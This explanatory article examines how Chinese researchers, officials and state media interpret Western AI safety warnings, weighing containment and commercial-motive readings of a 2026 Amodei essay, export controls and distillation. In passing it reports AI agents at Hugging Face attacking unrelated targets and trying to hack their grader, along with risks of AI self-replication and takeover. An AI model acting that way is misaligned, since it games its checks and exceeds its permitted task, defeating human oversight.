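# How Chinese researchers and policymakers receive Western AI safety warnings, and the motives they suspect

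## The warnings, their sources and their Chinese audience

Western scientists have warned for years that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Company executives and governments have since joined them, and some of the people giving these warnings also want the United States to hold back China's AI industry. Some Chinese researchers and officials suspect that the motive is containment, a policy of holding back China's technological progress to keep the United States ahead. Others suspect that American companies are protecting their market, or think the warnings rest on a mistaken or far-fetched picture of the technology. Still others, including several of China's most senior computer scientists, think the warnings are right.

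A safety warning is a public claim, meant to change what others do, that AI or a particular AI system could cause serious harm. A strategic motive is a reason for issuing a warning other than believing it, such as wanting to weaken a rival country or a competitor. The motive for a warning does not determine whether it is true.

### Warnings about AI and warnings about China

Many safety warnings are about advanced AI regardless of who builds it. They usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and often describe loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Other warnings are about China in particular, either its companies' models and methods or the prospect of a Chinese lead in AI. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the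 FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

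A listener in Beijing can accept the claim that AI might escape human control and still reject the claim that a Chinese lead in AI is dangerous. If AI agents can escape control, they can do so in San Francisco as easily as in Hangzhou, so the remedy applies to every developer, whereas the remedy for a Chinese lead applies only to China. A Chinese critic of the warnings may be responding to only one of these claims. When Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered a question about Amodei's essay, he condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but in the remarks that the press reported he neither affirmed nor denied that AI might escape control.

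Chinese officials also warn about a rival's AI. The weekend Amodei's essay appeared, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the subject in a government outlet. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

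### Who warns and who listens

The warnings come from people in very different positions. Some are independent scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, who led an international report on advanced AI for the British government. Others run companies that sell frontier models, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who have all called for moderation. Employees of these companies sometimes warn against their employers' work, and some resign over it. Governments also issue warnings, and only they can turn a warning into a legal restriction on others.

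*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), a pseudonymous account of a Beijing panel discussion, notes that Chinese media outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with figures such as Altman and Bengio, while English-speaking readers seldom see what Chinese intellectuals write on the same questions. Ignorance of the Western arguments is therefore a poor explanation for Chinese scepticism about them.

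Ministries and state media are the most visible part of the Chinese audience. The foreign ministry answers foreign statements at its press briefings, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces many of the rules on AI, and newspapers such as the Global Times and China Daily print editorials. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) describes several parts of the state competing for leadership on AI governance.

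Policy scholars get less publicity but have considerable influence on some questions. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University serves as a counsellor to the State Council (China's cabinet) and sits on the national expert committee for AI governance. Sheehan contrasts this with the United States, where technology executives dominate the debate. He says that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape policy in public, and that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. A Tsinghua professor's opinion may therefore be a better guide to future policy than a chief executive's.

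The scientists who direct the large state-backed laboratories overlap with this group. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. As of 2024, Gao Wen, who heads another major laboratory, was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

Company engineers mostly have no such access. They write on personal blogs and on the forums Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, where readers can reply. The newsletter ChinaTalk contrasts them with political analysts in Beijing, who use balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what Americans do and read American debates with long-standing distrust. The engineers, it says, built their careers in an international field and until recently assumed that their American colleagues shared their aims. If that is right, suspicion among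 engineers is more informative than suspicion among analysts, because it reflects a change of mind rather than a habit. This is one newsletter's judgement, though, based on reading and conversation.

### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers have to tell from context which one the writer means. Where the context is unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security", but most translators pick one. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an English version of a white paper by a leading Chinese think tank, has "AI Security" in its title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" for a Chinese standard on generative AI, although the standard covers issues ranging from algorithmic bias to how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system.

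English readers who see only the phrase "AI safety" cannot tell which risks Chinese regulators put first. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined a standard that the CAC released in March 2025. It lists 31 main risks, some of them familiar abroad, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies had signed a pledge on what its English version called "AI safety and security". Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standard, so Colville takes it as a fair guide to what they meant by the phrase.

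He concludes that Western observers, including Sheehan, have been too quick to see agreement between the two countries. His argument is stronger on the content of chatbots' answers, but *anquan* does not always mean censorship. The CAC has used the word for political content, but a framework issued under its guidance in September 2024 also used it for the risk that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the second version of that framework as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the dangers.

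The only way to tell what a document means by "safety" is to read it in context, as Sheehan does with the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the Party's economic and social blueprint. The official English text calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In the Chinese original, the clause comes after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, under the heading of public security, while a separate section deals with content produced by generative AI. Sheehan infers that the drafters had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, but he could not tell which ones.

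Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security". It appears in the terms for both "AI safety" and "national security" (*guojia anquan*), the ground on which Washington restricts chip sales. This may make it easier for Chinese readers to take a safety warning for a move in security policy, though that is a conjecture that would need testing. The shared word also gives force to an old Party phrase that Chinese policy advisers like to quote, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, falling behind the United States is itself a failure of *anquan*, to be weighed against the danger of a model that nobody can stop.

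### Export controls and open-weight models

Whenever Chinese commentators discuss the motives of the people who warn, they also bring up US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train frontier models, so the controls directly affect how fast Chinese companies can advance. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that by autumn 2026 exporters needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. In November the US government extended the requirement to chips bound for data centres in third countries that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026), which is responsible for the new rule, justified it on grounds of US national security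 and did not mention the risk of losing control of AI. The link between the controls and AI catastrophe comes from people like Amodei, who asked for both slower development and continued restrictions on China.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers have increasingly promoted such models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model and adapt it for defensive work, but they can also modify and redistribute it with little oversight. Because of this difference between companies, a warning against open weights affects Chinese companies most, whatever the motive behind it. Companies may also have self-interested reasons for releasing open models. At the March 2024 Beijing panel that Bit Wise translated, Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance (the owner of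 TikTok), said that the best company would never open its models and that the third or fourth might do so to gain some advantage.

### How to read Chinese public statements

Chinese experts' public statements are evidence of what they believe, but the quality of that evidence varies with the subject. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in *Logogram*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, sets out a sensible way of grading it. Experts generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines. Prominent people may at times repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they agree with it. Where the leadership has not yet settled on a position, experts have considerable freedom, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

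Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, came up against a limit of this kind in September 2026. He wrote on his blog that AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few technology companies own nearly everything. He began to describe the communist future but broke off, saying he feared the censors would not pass the rest. In the same post he criticized Anthropic harshly and showed no such caution. Five days later the post was still online and had drawn sympathetic coverage, some of it from a state-owned outlet. Liu may well believe everything he wrote about Anthropic, but an engineer who believed the opposite would have had more reason to hesitate, and if he kept silent, readers would not learn of his view.

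Speakers at the Beijing panel of March 2024 debated openly. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had heard that 95% of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety. He asked whether AI developers should spend 10% or 15% of theirs on safety, since their technology might lead to human extinction. He and Li Hang disagreed at length about whether large models would make small ones redundant. Xue Lan doubted that the state could pool the country's computing resources, although a government agency was working on a plan to do roughly that. No official line required these remarks, so they are better evidence of what the speakers believed than a denunciation of Washington made just after the foreign ministry has issued its own.

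Most of the Chinese statements on AI risk that *Logogram* collects are in Chinese, many come from speeches to wholly Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. This is good evidence that they were not made to impress foreigners. Strategic motives can still play a part, as they can in the West. The newsletter allows that some experts may speak up to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists. Money can matter too, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, an early voice on the weaknesses of deep learning, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

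Articles in state newspapers require a different kind of caution. On 13 September 2026, a Global Times editorial attacked Amodei's essay as a plan to contain China. The newspaper published Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a day later, and Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, two days after that. Both articles quote or paraphrase "Chinese experts". Those in Qi's article said that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to do so share one purpose, the containment of China. The experts may have been sincere, but the newspaper chose them after it had published its own opinion, and readers cannot know whom it passed over or who declined to comment. Such articles are good evidence of the official line and show that some credentialed people will support it in print. Finding out how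 many of their colleagues agree would require surveys with a defined population, and public opinion in China would have to be measured separately.

### Events from March 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models
- October 2023: Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative
- November 2023: Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI, with China among the signatories
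- March 2024: Beijing meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on "red lines" for AI
- July 2024: Third Plenum decision
- September 2024: China's first AI Safety Governance Framework
- December 2024: Chinese companies' pledge on AI safety and security
- January 2025: release of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1
- February 2025: launch of China's self-described counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the subject of a study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025)
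- April 2025: Politburo study session at which, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #20*, the leadership first spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI
- September 2025: second version of the governance framework
- July 2026: intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models
- 12 September 2026: Amodei's essay
- Late September 2026: agreement between the two presidents that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported
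- November 2026: new US rule on remote access to chips, and the Shenzhen meeting covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*

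## The view that the warnings are meant to contain China

The suspicion that the warnings are meant to contain China has the most evidence behind it when the same person warns of catastrophe and asks for measures against China. Dario Amodei did both on 12 September 2026, and his Chinese critics could read what he proposed for their country.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). His other reason was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same tendencies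 could have caused a catastrophe.

He also explained why he had not asked for a slowdown earlier. When others called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, so nobody could have used the time well. By 2026 that had changed, and he believed an extra year or two of research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

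He called the remedy pacing. Companies would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had done so. Anthropic would start immediately by giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible.

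China matters to the plan well before that last stage. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes the rule for the slowdown among democracies, which is that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian regimes. Amodei wrote that if they slowed by more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible".

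Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted policymakers to prevent "unauthorized distillation" by companies in authoritarian countries, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In a passage that the Global Times quoted, he predicted that these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expected AI to matter most to the balance of power. He feared that AI could otherwise give the Chinese Communist Party military dominance over the democracies, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, a Polish news report.

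In a sentence quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, he also conceded that pacing on a global scale would require China's cooperation, because China has by far the most advanced AI of any autocracy.

A rough estimate of America's lead shows why Amodei asked for restrictions and cooperation together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and says the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow American models closely through distillation and other means. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. On ChinaTalk's figures, the existing lead would allow little more than half a year of slowdown, and he could get the rest only by lengthening the lead or persuading China to slow down too. The same article argues that a slower America would lose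 less of its lead than people expect, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

### The responses from Beijing

The Global Times, a state-run tabloid, responded within a day. Its editorial of 13 September, covered in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), granted that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety, but called it a "Cold War playbook". The tabloid said Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's AI, preserve American hegemony over advanced technology and exclude China from global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would make loss of control, one of Amodei's own worries, more likely. An editorial does not commit the government as a ministry's statement does.

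Xiang Ligang put the objection more precisely the same day. The Global Times describes him as a veteran observer of telecoms and technology policy and mentions no official post. He called Amodei's proposals "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile", and said they contradicted each other. Amodei admitted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet he wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models, with the stated aim of widening the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, told the newspaper that mature governance means keeping humans in control of AI, whoever develops it, rather than deciding who may develop it. Liu also suspected a commercial motive, as did Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University.

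The government was more restrained. Answering a question on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should jointly promote its open and inclusive development. He also condemned fearmongering and confrontation as obstacles to global governance, according to the Global Times reporter Chen, who gives a longer account of his reply than the foreign press did. Guo did not allege containment in his reported remarks. The Global Times and people it interviewed did, among them Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, who said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. The commerce ministry issued a statement on distillation three days before the essay appeared, though Stan and some others present it as a reply to the essay.

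Chen Yixin's article was not a reply to Amodei either. Chen, the minister of state security, outranks everyone else quoted here, and he was writing for *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. ChinaTalk dates the article to 12 September, the day Amodei published, while other reports date it to the 13th. A minister's major article in an official magazine probably takes more than a day to prepare, and in the passages that ChinaTalk translates, Chen criticises American policy in general. He wrote that certain countries, "in the name of" protecting national security, use trade blacklists, technology controls, monopolies over industry standards and closed-source ecosystems to keep others from importing advanced technology.

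The pretext Chen describes is national security, and he did not need warnings about runaway AI to conclude that the United States was holding China back. A Chinese official can also believe that the United States is containing China and still fear AI. The Korea Times quotes Chen's warning that foreign spy agencies are using AI to harvest state data, trade secrets and citizens' personal information, and that in the hands of "hostile forces" it could threaten China's political system.

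### The reception in early 2025

Amodei called for export controls long before he asked anyone to slow down. On 6 January, Amodei (2025) and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that they expected AI to be smarter than Nobel laureates in most sciences by 2027. They argued that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to secure a historic advantage for the United States, and that the country needed both "proactive development efforts and strong export controls". DeepSeek released its R1 model two weeks later, and Amodei published an essay defending the controls before the end of the month. He then discussed the same themes in an interview with ChinaTalk.

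ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, from February 2025, describes how Chinese readers reacted to that interview. Several WeChat accounts published full translations, including his views on export controls. One translation that contained his remarks on authoritarian government disappeared from WeChat, though others with the same passage stayed up. The newsletter selected the reactions from bloggers and from accounts about technology and investment, so they cannot show how common any of these opinions was.

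Many of the writers were pleased. DeepSeek had just shown that a Chinese company could come close to the American leaders, and some took Amodei's concern as proof that China was now a serious competitor. Others were already suspicious. One account said nobody would deny that AI safety was important, but warned readers about people who use it as a shield for technological hegemony. Another complained of double standards, since Amodei had rated DeepSeek the worst on safety while suggesting that its engineers come to work in America.

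An investment blogger gave a more detailed version of this reasoning, arguing that Amodei thought containing China was more urgent than AI safety because only a large American lead would give the United States time to refine and regulate its own technology. In ChinaTalk's translation, the blogger objects that this argument quietly shifts responsibility for the risks of AI onto China. Nineteen months later, Amodei asked for a lead "as large as possible" so that democracies would have room to slow down, which closely matched the blogger's account of his reasoning.

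In January 2025 Amodei wanted the controls to accompany rapid American development, but by September 2026 he wanted them to accompany a slowdown. The proposed restrictions on China had also expanded from chips to include distillation. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 had called on policymakers to tighten controls on computing power and disrupt distillation so that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by that year. The foreign ministry was now answering questions about a private executive's essay.

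The mood among Chinese engineers had also changed since early 2025, when they could still take a mention from Amodei as a compliment. In a September 2026 blog post, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he had joined DeepSeek and stayed because it gives powerful AI to everyone. According to ChinaTalk, comments on the post and on technical forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". The newsletter attributes this reaction to engineers discovering that some Americans believed they were fighting a new Cold War.

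### The argument in steps

Chinese critics rarely set the argument out in full. Put together from what they said, it runs as follows.

1. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and the outputs of American models from Chinese companies.
2. He expects this to slow China and widen the American lead.
3. He would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows.
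4. Holding back another country's technology to keep one's own country ahead is containment.
5. Amodei's plan is therefore, at least in part, a plan to contain China.
6. Someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI would not endanger the Chinese cooperation that he says he needs for the sake of a wider lead.
7. Amodei's fear of AI is therefore a pretext for containment.

The essay supports the argument up to the conclusion that the plan would contain China. Amodei himself wrote the premises about restrictions, the wider lead and the limit on slowing down, and the rest depends on what "containment" means. He might reject the word. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, a hostile commentary, notes that he denies wanting an AI Cold War, though he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". But the Global Times described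 that part of the essay fairly when it wrote that the essay was full of containment provisions.

Nothing in the essay supports the further claim that the fear of AI is a pretext. That claim depends entirely on an assumption about how a sincerely frightened person would behave, and the main support for it is Xiang's charge of contradiction. Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction, because rivals can compete and still bargain over a common danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Amodei cited those talks himself.

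However, several people outside China also see a practical conflict between export controls and cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would consist of while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Falcucci, who thinks the case for export controls may be sound, doubts that China will negotiate after hearing itself called a "grave danger". Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes that Washington use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. If these critics are right, Amodei's plan may well fail when it needs China's cooperation. That would be a serious fault in the plan but weak evidence of bad faith, since people often sincerely propose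 unworkable plans.

Amodei's record gives the suspicion better support. He wanted export controls when he was urging America to develop AI quickly, and he still wanted them when he was urging it to slow down. A listener may reasonably suspect that his support for the controls came before his argument for slowing down. It did, and he has never hidden the reason, which is that he does not want an authoritarian government to lead in AI. His record therefore shows that he has a motive for the controls apart from pacing, but it does not show that he is only pretending to fear AI.

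People in Washington told Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, that stricter controls would put the United States far enough ahead to feel comfortable limiting the pace of AI development. When Qian asked how far ahead that was, nobody had a clear answer. Americans had kept describing China as catching up or even winning, although evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind. Qian attributes this to anxiety and expects "get ahead first" to become a standing argument against any limit on the speed of development. If no lead ever feels large enough, the United States will restrict China without ever slowing down itself. The plan would then amount to containment in practice, even if the safety case were entirely sincere. This version of the containment view has the best support because it doesn't depend on knowing Amodei's motives.

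A conclusion about Amodei would apply to only one of the people issuing warnings. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed general support for the essay, but TVN24 reports that they did not address its demands concerning China. A suspicious reader can take their silence as agreement. Many other safety warnings contain no provisions on China, and the premises listed above do not concern the people who gave those warnings.

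### Fearing both AI and an authoritarian lead

The case for Amodei's sincerity rests on his beliefs that AI multiplies the power of whoever has it and may escape the control of whoever builds it. He therefore wants to prevent governments he does not trust with power from developing it first, but without anyone building it in a hurry. A long lead would make both possible, because the leader could spend time on safety work without being overtaken. On this view, chip controls help make a slowdown possible. The day after publishing, Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

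ChinaTalk considers his wish for a democratic lead in AI sincere and says this is hard to get across in China. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, the newsletter's writer explained his reasoning to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years: he believes in liberal democracy and expects AI to increase national power enormously, so he wants democracies to dominate it. The attendee found this almost too simple to be true and asked whether there was nothing else. According to ChinaTalk, political analysts in Beijing look for a well-coordinated plot against China and often overlook how deep American convictions run and how much the Americans who hold them quarrel with one another.

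One of those quarrels counts heavily against the pretext theory. On 14 September, President Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Trump also wants to keep China behind. NDTV describes this as the point on which he and Amodei agree, and the experts quoted in the Global Times said much the same. But that shared aim cannot explain why they disagree about a slowdown. If Amodei wanted only to contain China, he could have asked for chip controls without a slowdown, as Trump does. The government already restricts chips on national security grounds and doesn't need warnings about AI escaping control to justify doing so. Amodei's essay didn't follow Washington's policy on chips either. It asked for more than the administration was willing to do, since Trump had been open to selling China semiconductors such as Nvidia's H200.

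Chinese critics can fairly reply that Amodei's slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A slowdown on those terms does little to prove good faith, and in September he had committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting outside evaluators. He went further in a sequel at the end of November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the sequel's proposed principles for AI legislation, which include testing, auditing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such rules would bind Anthropic too, if Congress passed them. Actual concessions by American companies, such as pausing their own training, are better evidence of motive than anything their executives write.

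Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises another objection, about the two fears themselves. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. If it would not, a lead in building such a system is no advantage to anyone. Amodei's position answers this objection only if the leader uses its lead to slow down, but in January 2025 he was still recommending that the United States use its lead to advance faster.

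In the interview of early 2025, Amodei defended himself against the charge of hostility to China. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that he was concerned about a form of government and how it would use the technology, and that this was "not about animus against a country". He said his view would be completely different if China had taken a more liberal path over the previous 10 or 15 years. That may reassure American listeners, but Chen Yixin's article gives absolute priority to the security of China's political system, and an official who shares that priority will hear that the system itself is the reason for the controls. The more such an official believes Amodei is sincere, the less he will expect the restrictions to end, because the Party cannot satisfy Amodei without changing how it governs.

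## The view that the warnings serve the companies that make them

A company can gain from warning about its own product even if no government has a plan to hold China back. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, reprinted the Global Times interviews about Amodei's essay under the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

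According to a China Daily piece quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, Amodei and the executives who backed him wanted to blunt China's AI advance, win a favourable policy environment at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. Only the first aim is about containment, since American companies would have the other two even if China had no AI industry.

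### Danger as advertising

Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful, mysterious and even dangerous than it is. Anyone who says that a model could break into the world's computer networks is also claiming that it has exceptional computer skills, which customers pay for.

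Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic's report of 4 June. Anthropic warned that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years, and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. As evidence, it disclosed that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. It also said that its Mythos Preview model had sped up code 52-fold in an optimization test. The Fudan analysis observes that these figures, offered as signs of danger, also show investors how advanced the company's technology is.

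The analysis makes the same argument about Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to about 40 organizations. By June about 150 had access, including NATO. On this reading, customers could conclude that Anthropic had both discovered the threat and built the best defence against it.

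However, a warning can be good publicity and still be accurate, as it would be if Mythos Preview did find thousands of vulnerabilities. Liu charges that companies exaggerate, and only evidence about the models can establish that. The Fudan analysis cites the American AI critic Gary Marcus, who argued that Anthropic's figures showed faster programming under human supervision rather than a system improving itself. His objection doesn't depend on whether Anthropic has a commercial motive.

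### Strategic importance and barriers to entry

Liu also said that once people believe AI will decide national security and even the future of civilization, they treat an AI developer as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. In his view, this gives the company more weight in policy, raises the barriers for newcomers and increases its valuation. He thought the talk of a Chinese threat both helped the United States compete with China and made a few companies look more valuable.

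In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui explain how a testing rule might act as a barrier to Anthropic's competitors. Amodei proposed in an 11 June essay on AI policy that developers should have to let qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so the rule would cost it little more. Yao and Guo expect startups, universities and open-source developers to bear much heavier costs, which would turn Anthropic's experience with safety into a market advantage.

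How far this is true depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. A high threshold would exempt most startups and university laboratories, which cannot afford to train models large enough to reach it, so the cost of complying would fall mainly on Anthropic's big competitors. Almost any safety rule, including a worthwhile one, favours companies that already comply with it.

The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveys Chinese commentary on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The US government had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for companies from hostile countries. Several commentators argued that American technology firms promote national security narratives to show how important they are, and so strengthen the state's claim to control what they make.

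The day after Amodei's June essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models. The company could not easily separate users by nationality, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. Yao and Guo take this as a warning to companies that tie their strategy to state power. It also makes the benefit to a company of being "strategic infrastructure" less obvious than Liu suggests, though it doesn't refute him, since executives can misjudge what a policy will bring them.

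### Cheaper Chinese rivals

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American models and technology to protect Anthropic's advantage. She said Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost and performance, and in the global developer community. She presented this commercial motive as one of several considerations behind his remarks.

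The competition she describes is real. Tom's Hardware reports that many users have moved from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and a version of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A ban on distillation would take away one way Chinese labs keep up. Rules against open weights would hurt them more, because they win developers abroad by giving models away.

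Other Chinese writers make the accusation without explaining how the company would profit. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, Tang and Hu (2026) wrote that Anthropic's May paper on AI leadership in 2028 was essentially meant to safeguard the company's commercial interests, and that true high-tech enterprises despise the suppression of foreign competitors. Three weeks later, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the same newspaper, attributed the company's behavior to anxiety instead. Both explanations could be true, but a company acting out of anxiety may sincerely believe its own warnings.

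Xiao's explanation fits the measures against China well, but it does less to explain the call for American companies to slow down. A company worried about cheap competitors would not normally give them time to catch up. She could answer that Amodei wanted to slow down only as far as the American lead allowed, and to lengthen that lead by restricting China. Anthropic could then slow down without losing its position, though doing so would still delay the products it hopes will keep it ahead.

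The Chinese technology site 36Kr suspected a different commercial purpose when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation in February. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, 36Kr argued that the accusation was a lobbying document, timed to win Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon by invoking a Chinese threat. If so, it failed, since Trump barred the company from federal contracts within days.

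### Investors and the stock-market listings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for a slowdown. According to the first Fudan University analysis, the company raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it confidentially filed a draft registration for a stock-market listing, and three days later it published the report calling for a pause. The analysis argues that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors and makes investors willing to pay more for the company. It calls reinforcing that reputation just before a listing "commercially understandable".

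The same suspicion returned in September, when the sums were larger. A DoNews column, *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, cited foreign press reports that Anthropic might list as early as October at more than $2 trillion. Another Chinese commentary, published in translation by the newsletter Sinocism, linked Amodei's grand vision to the listing. It said Anthropic would use a story about AI transforming the world's productivity to tell investors that its potential market could exceed $30 trillion. That pitch depends on AI being useful and would work even if AI weren't dangerous.

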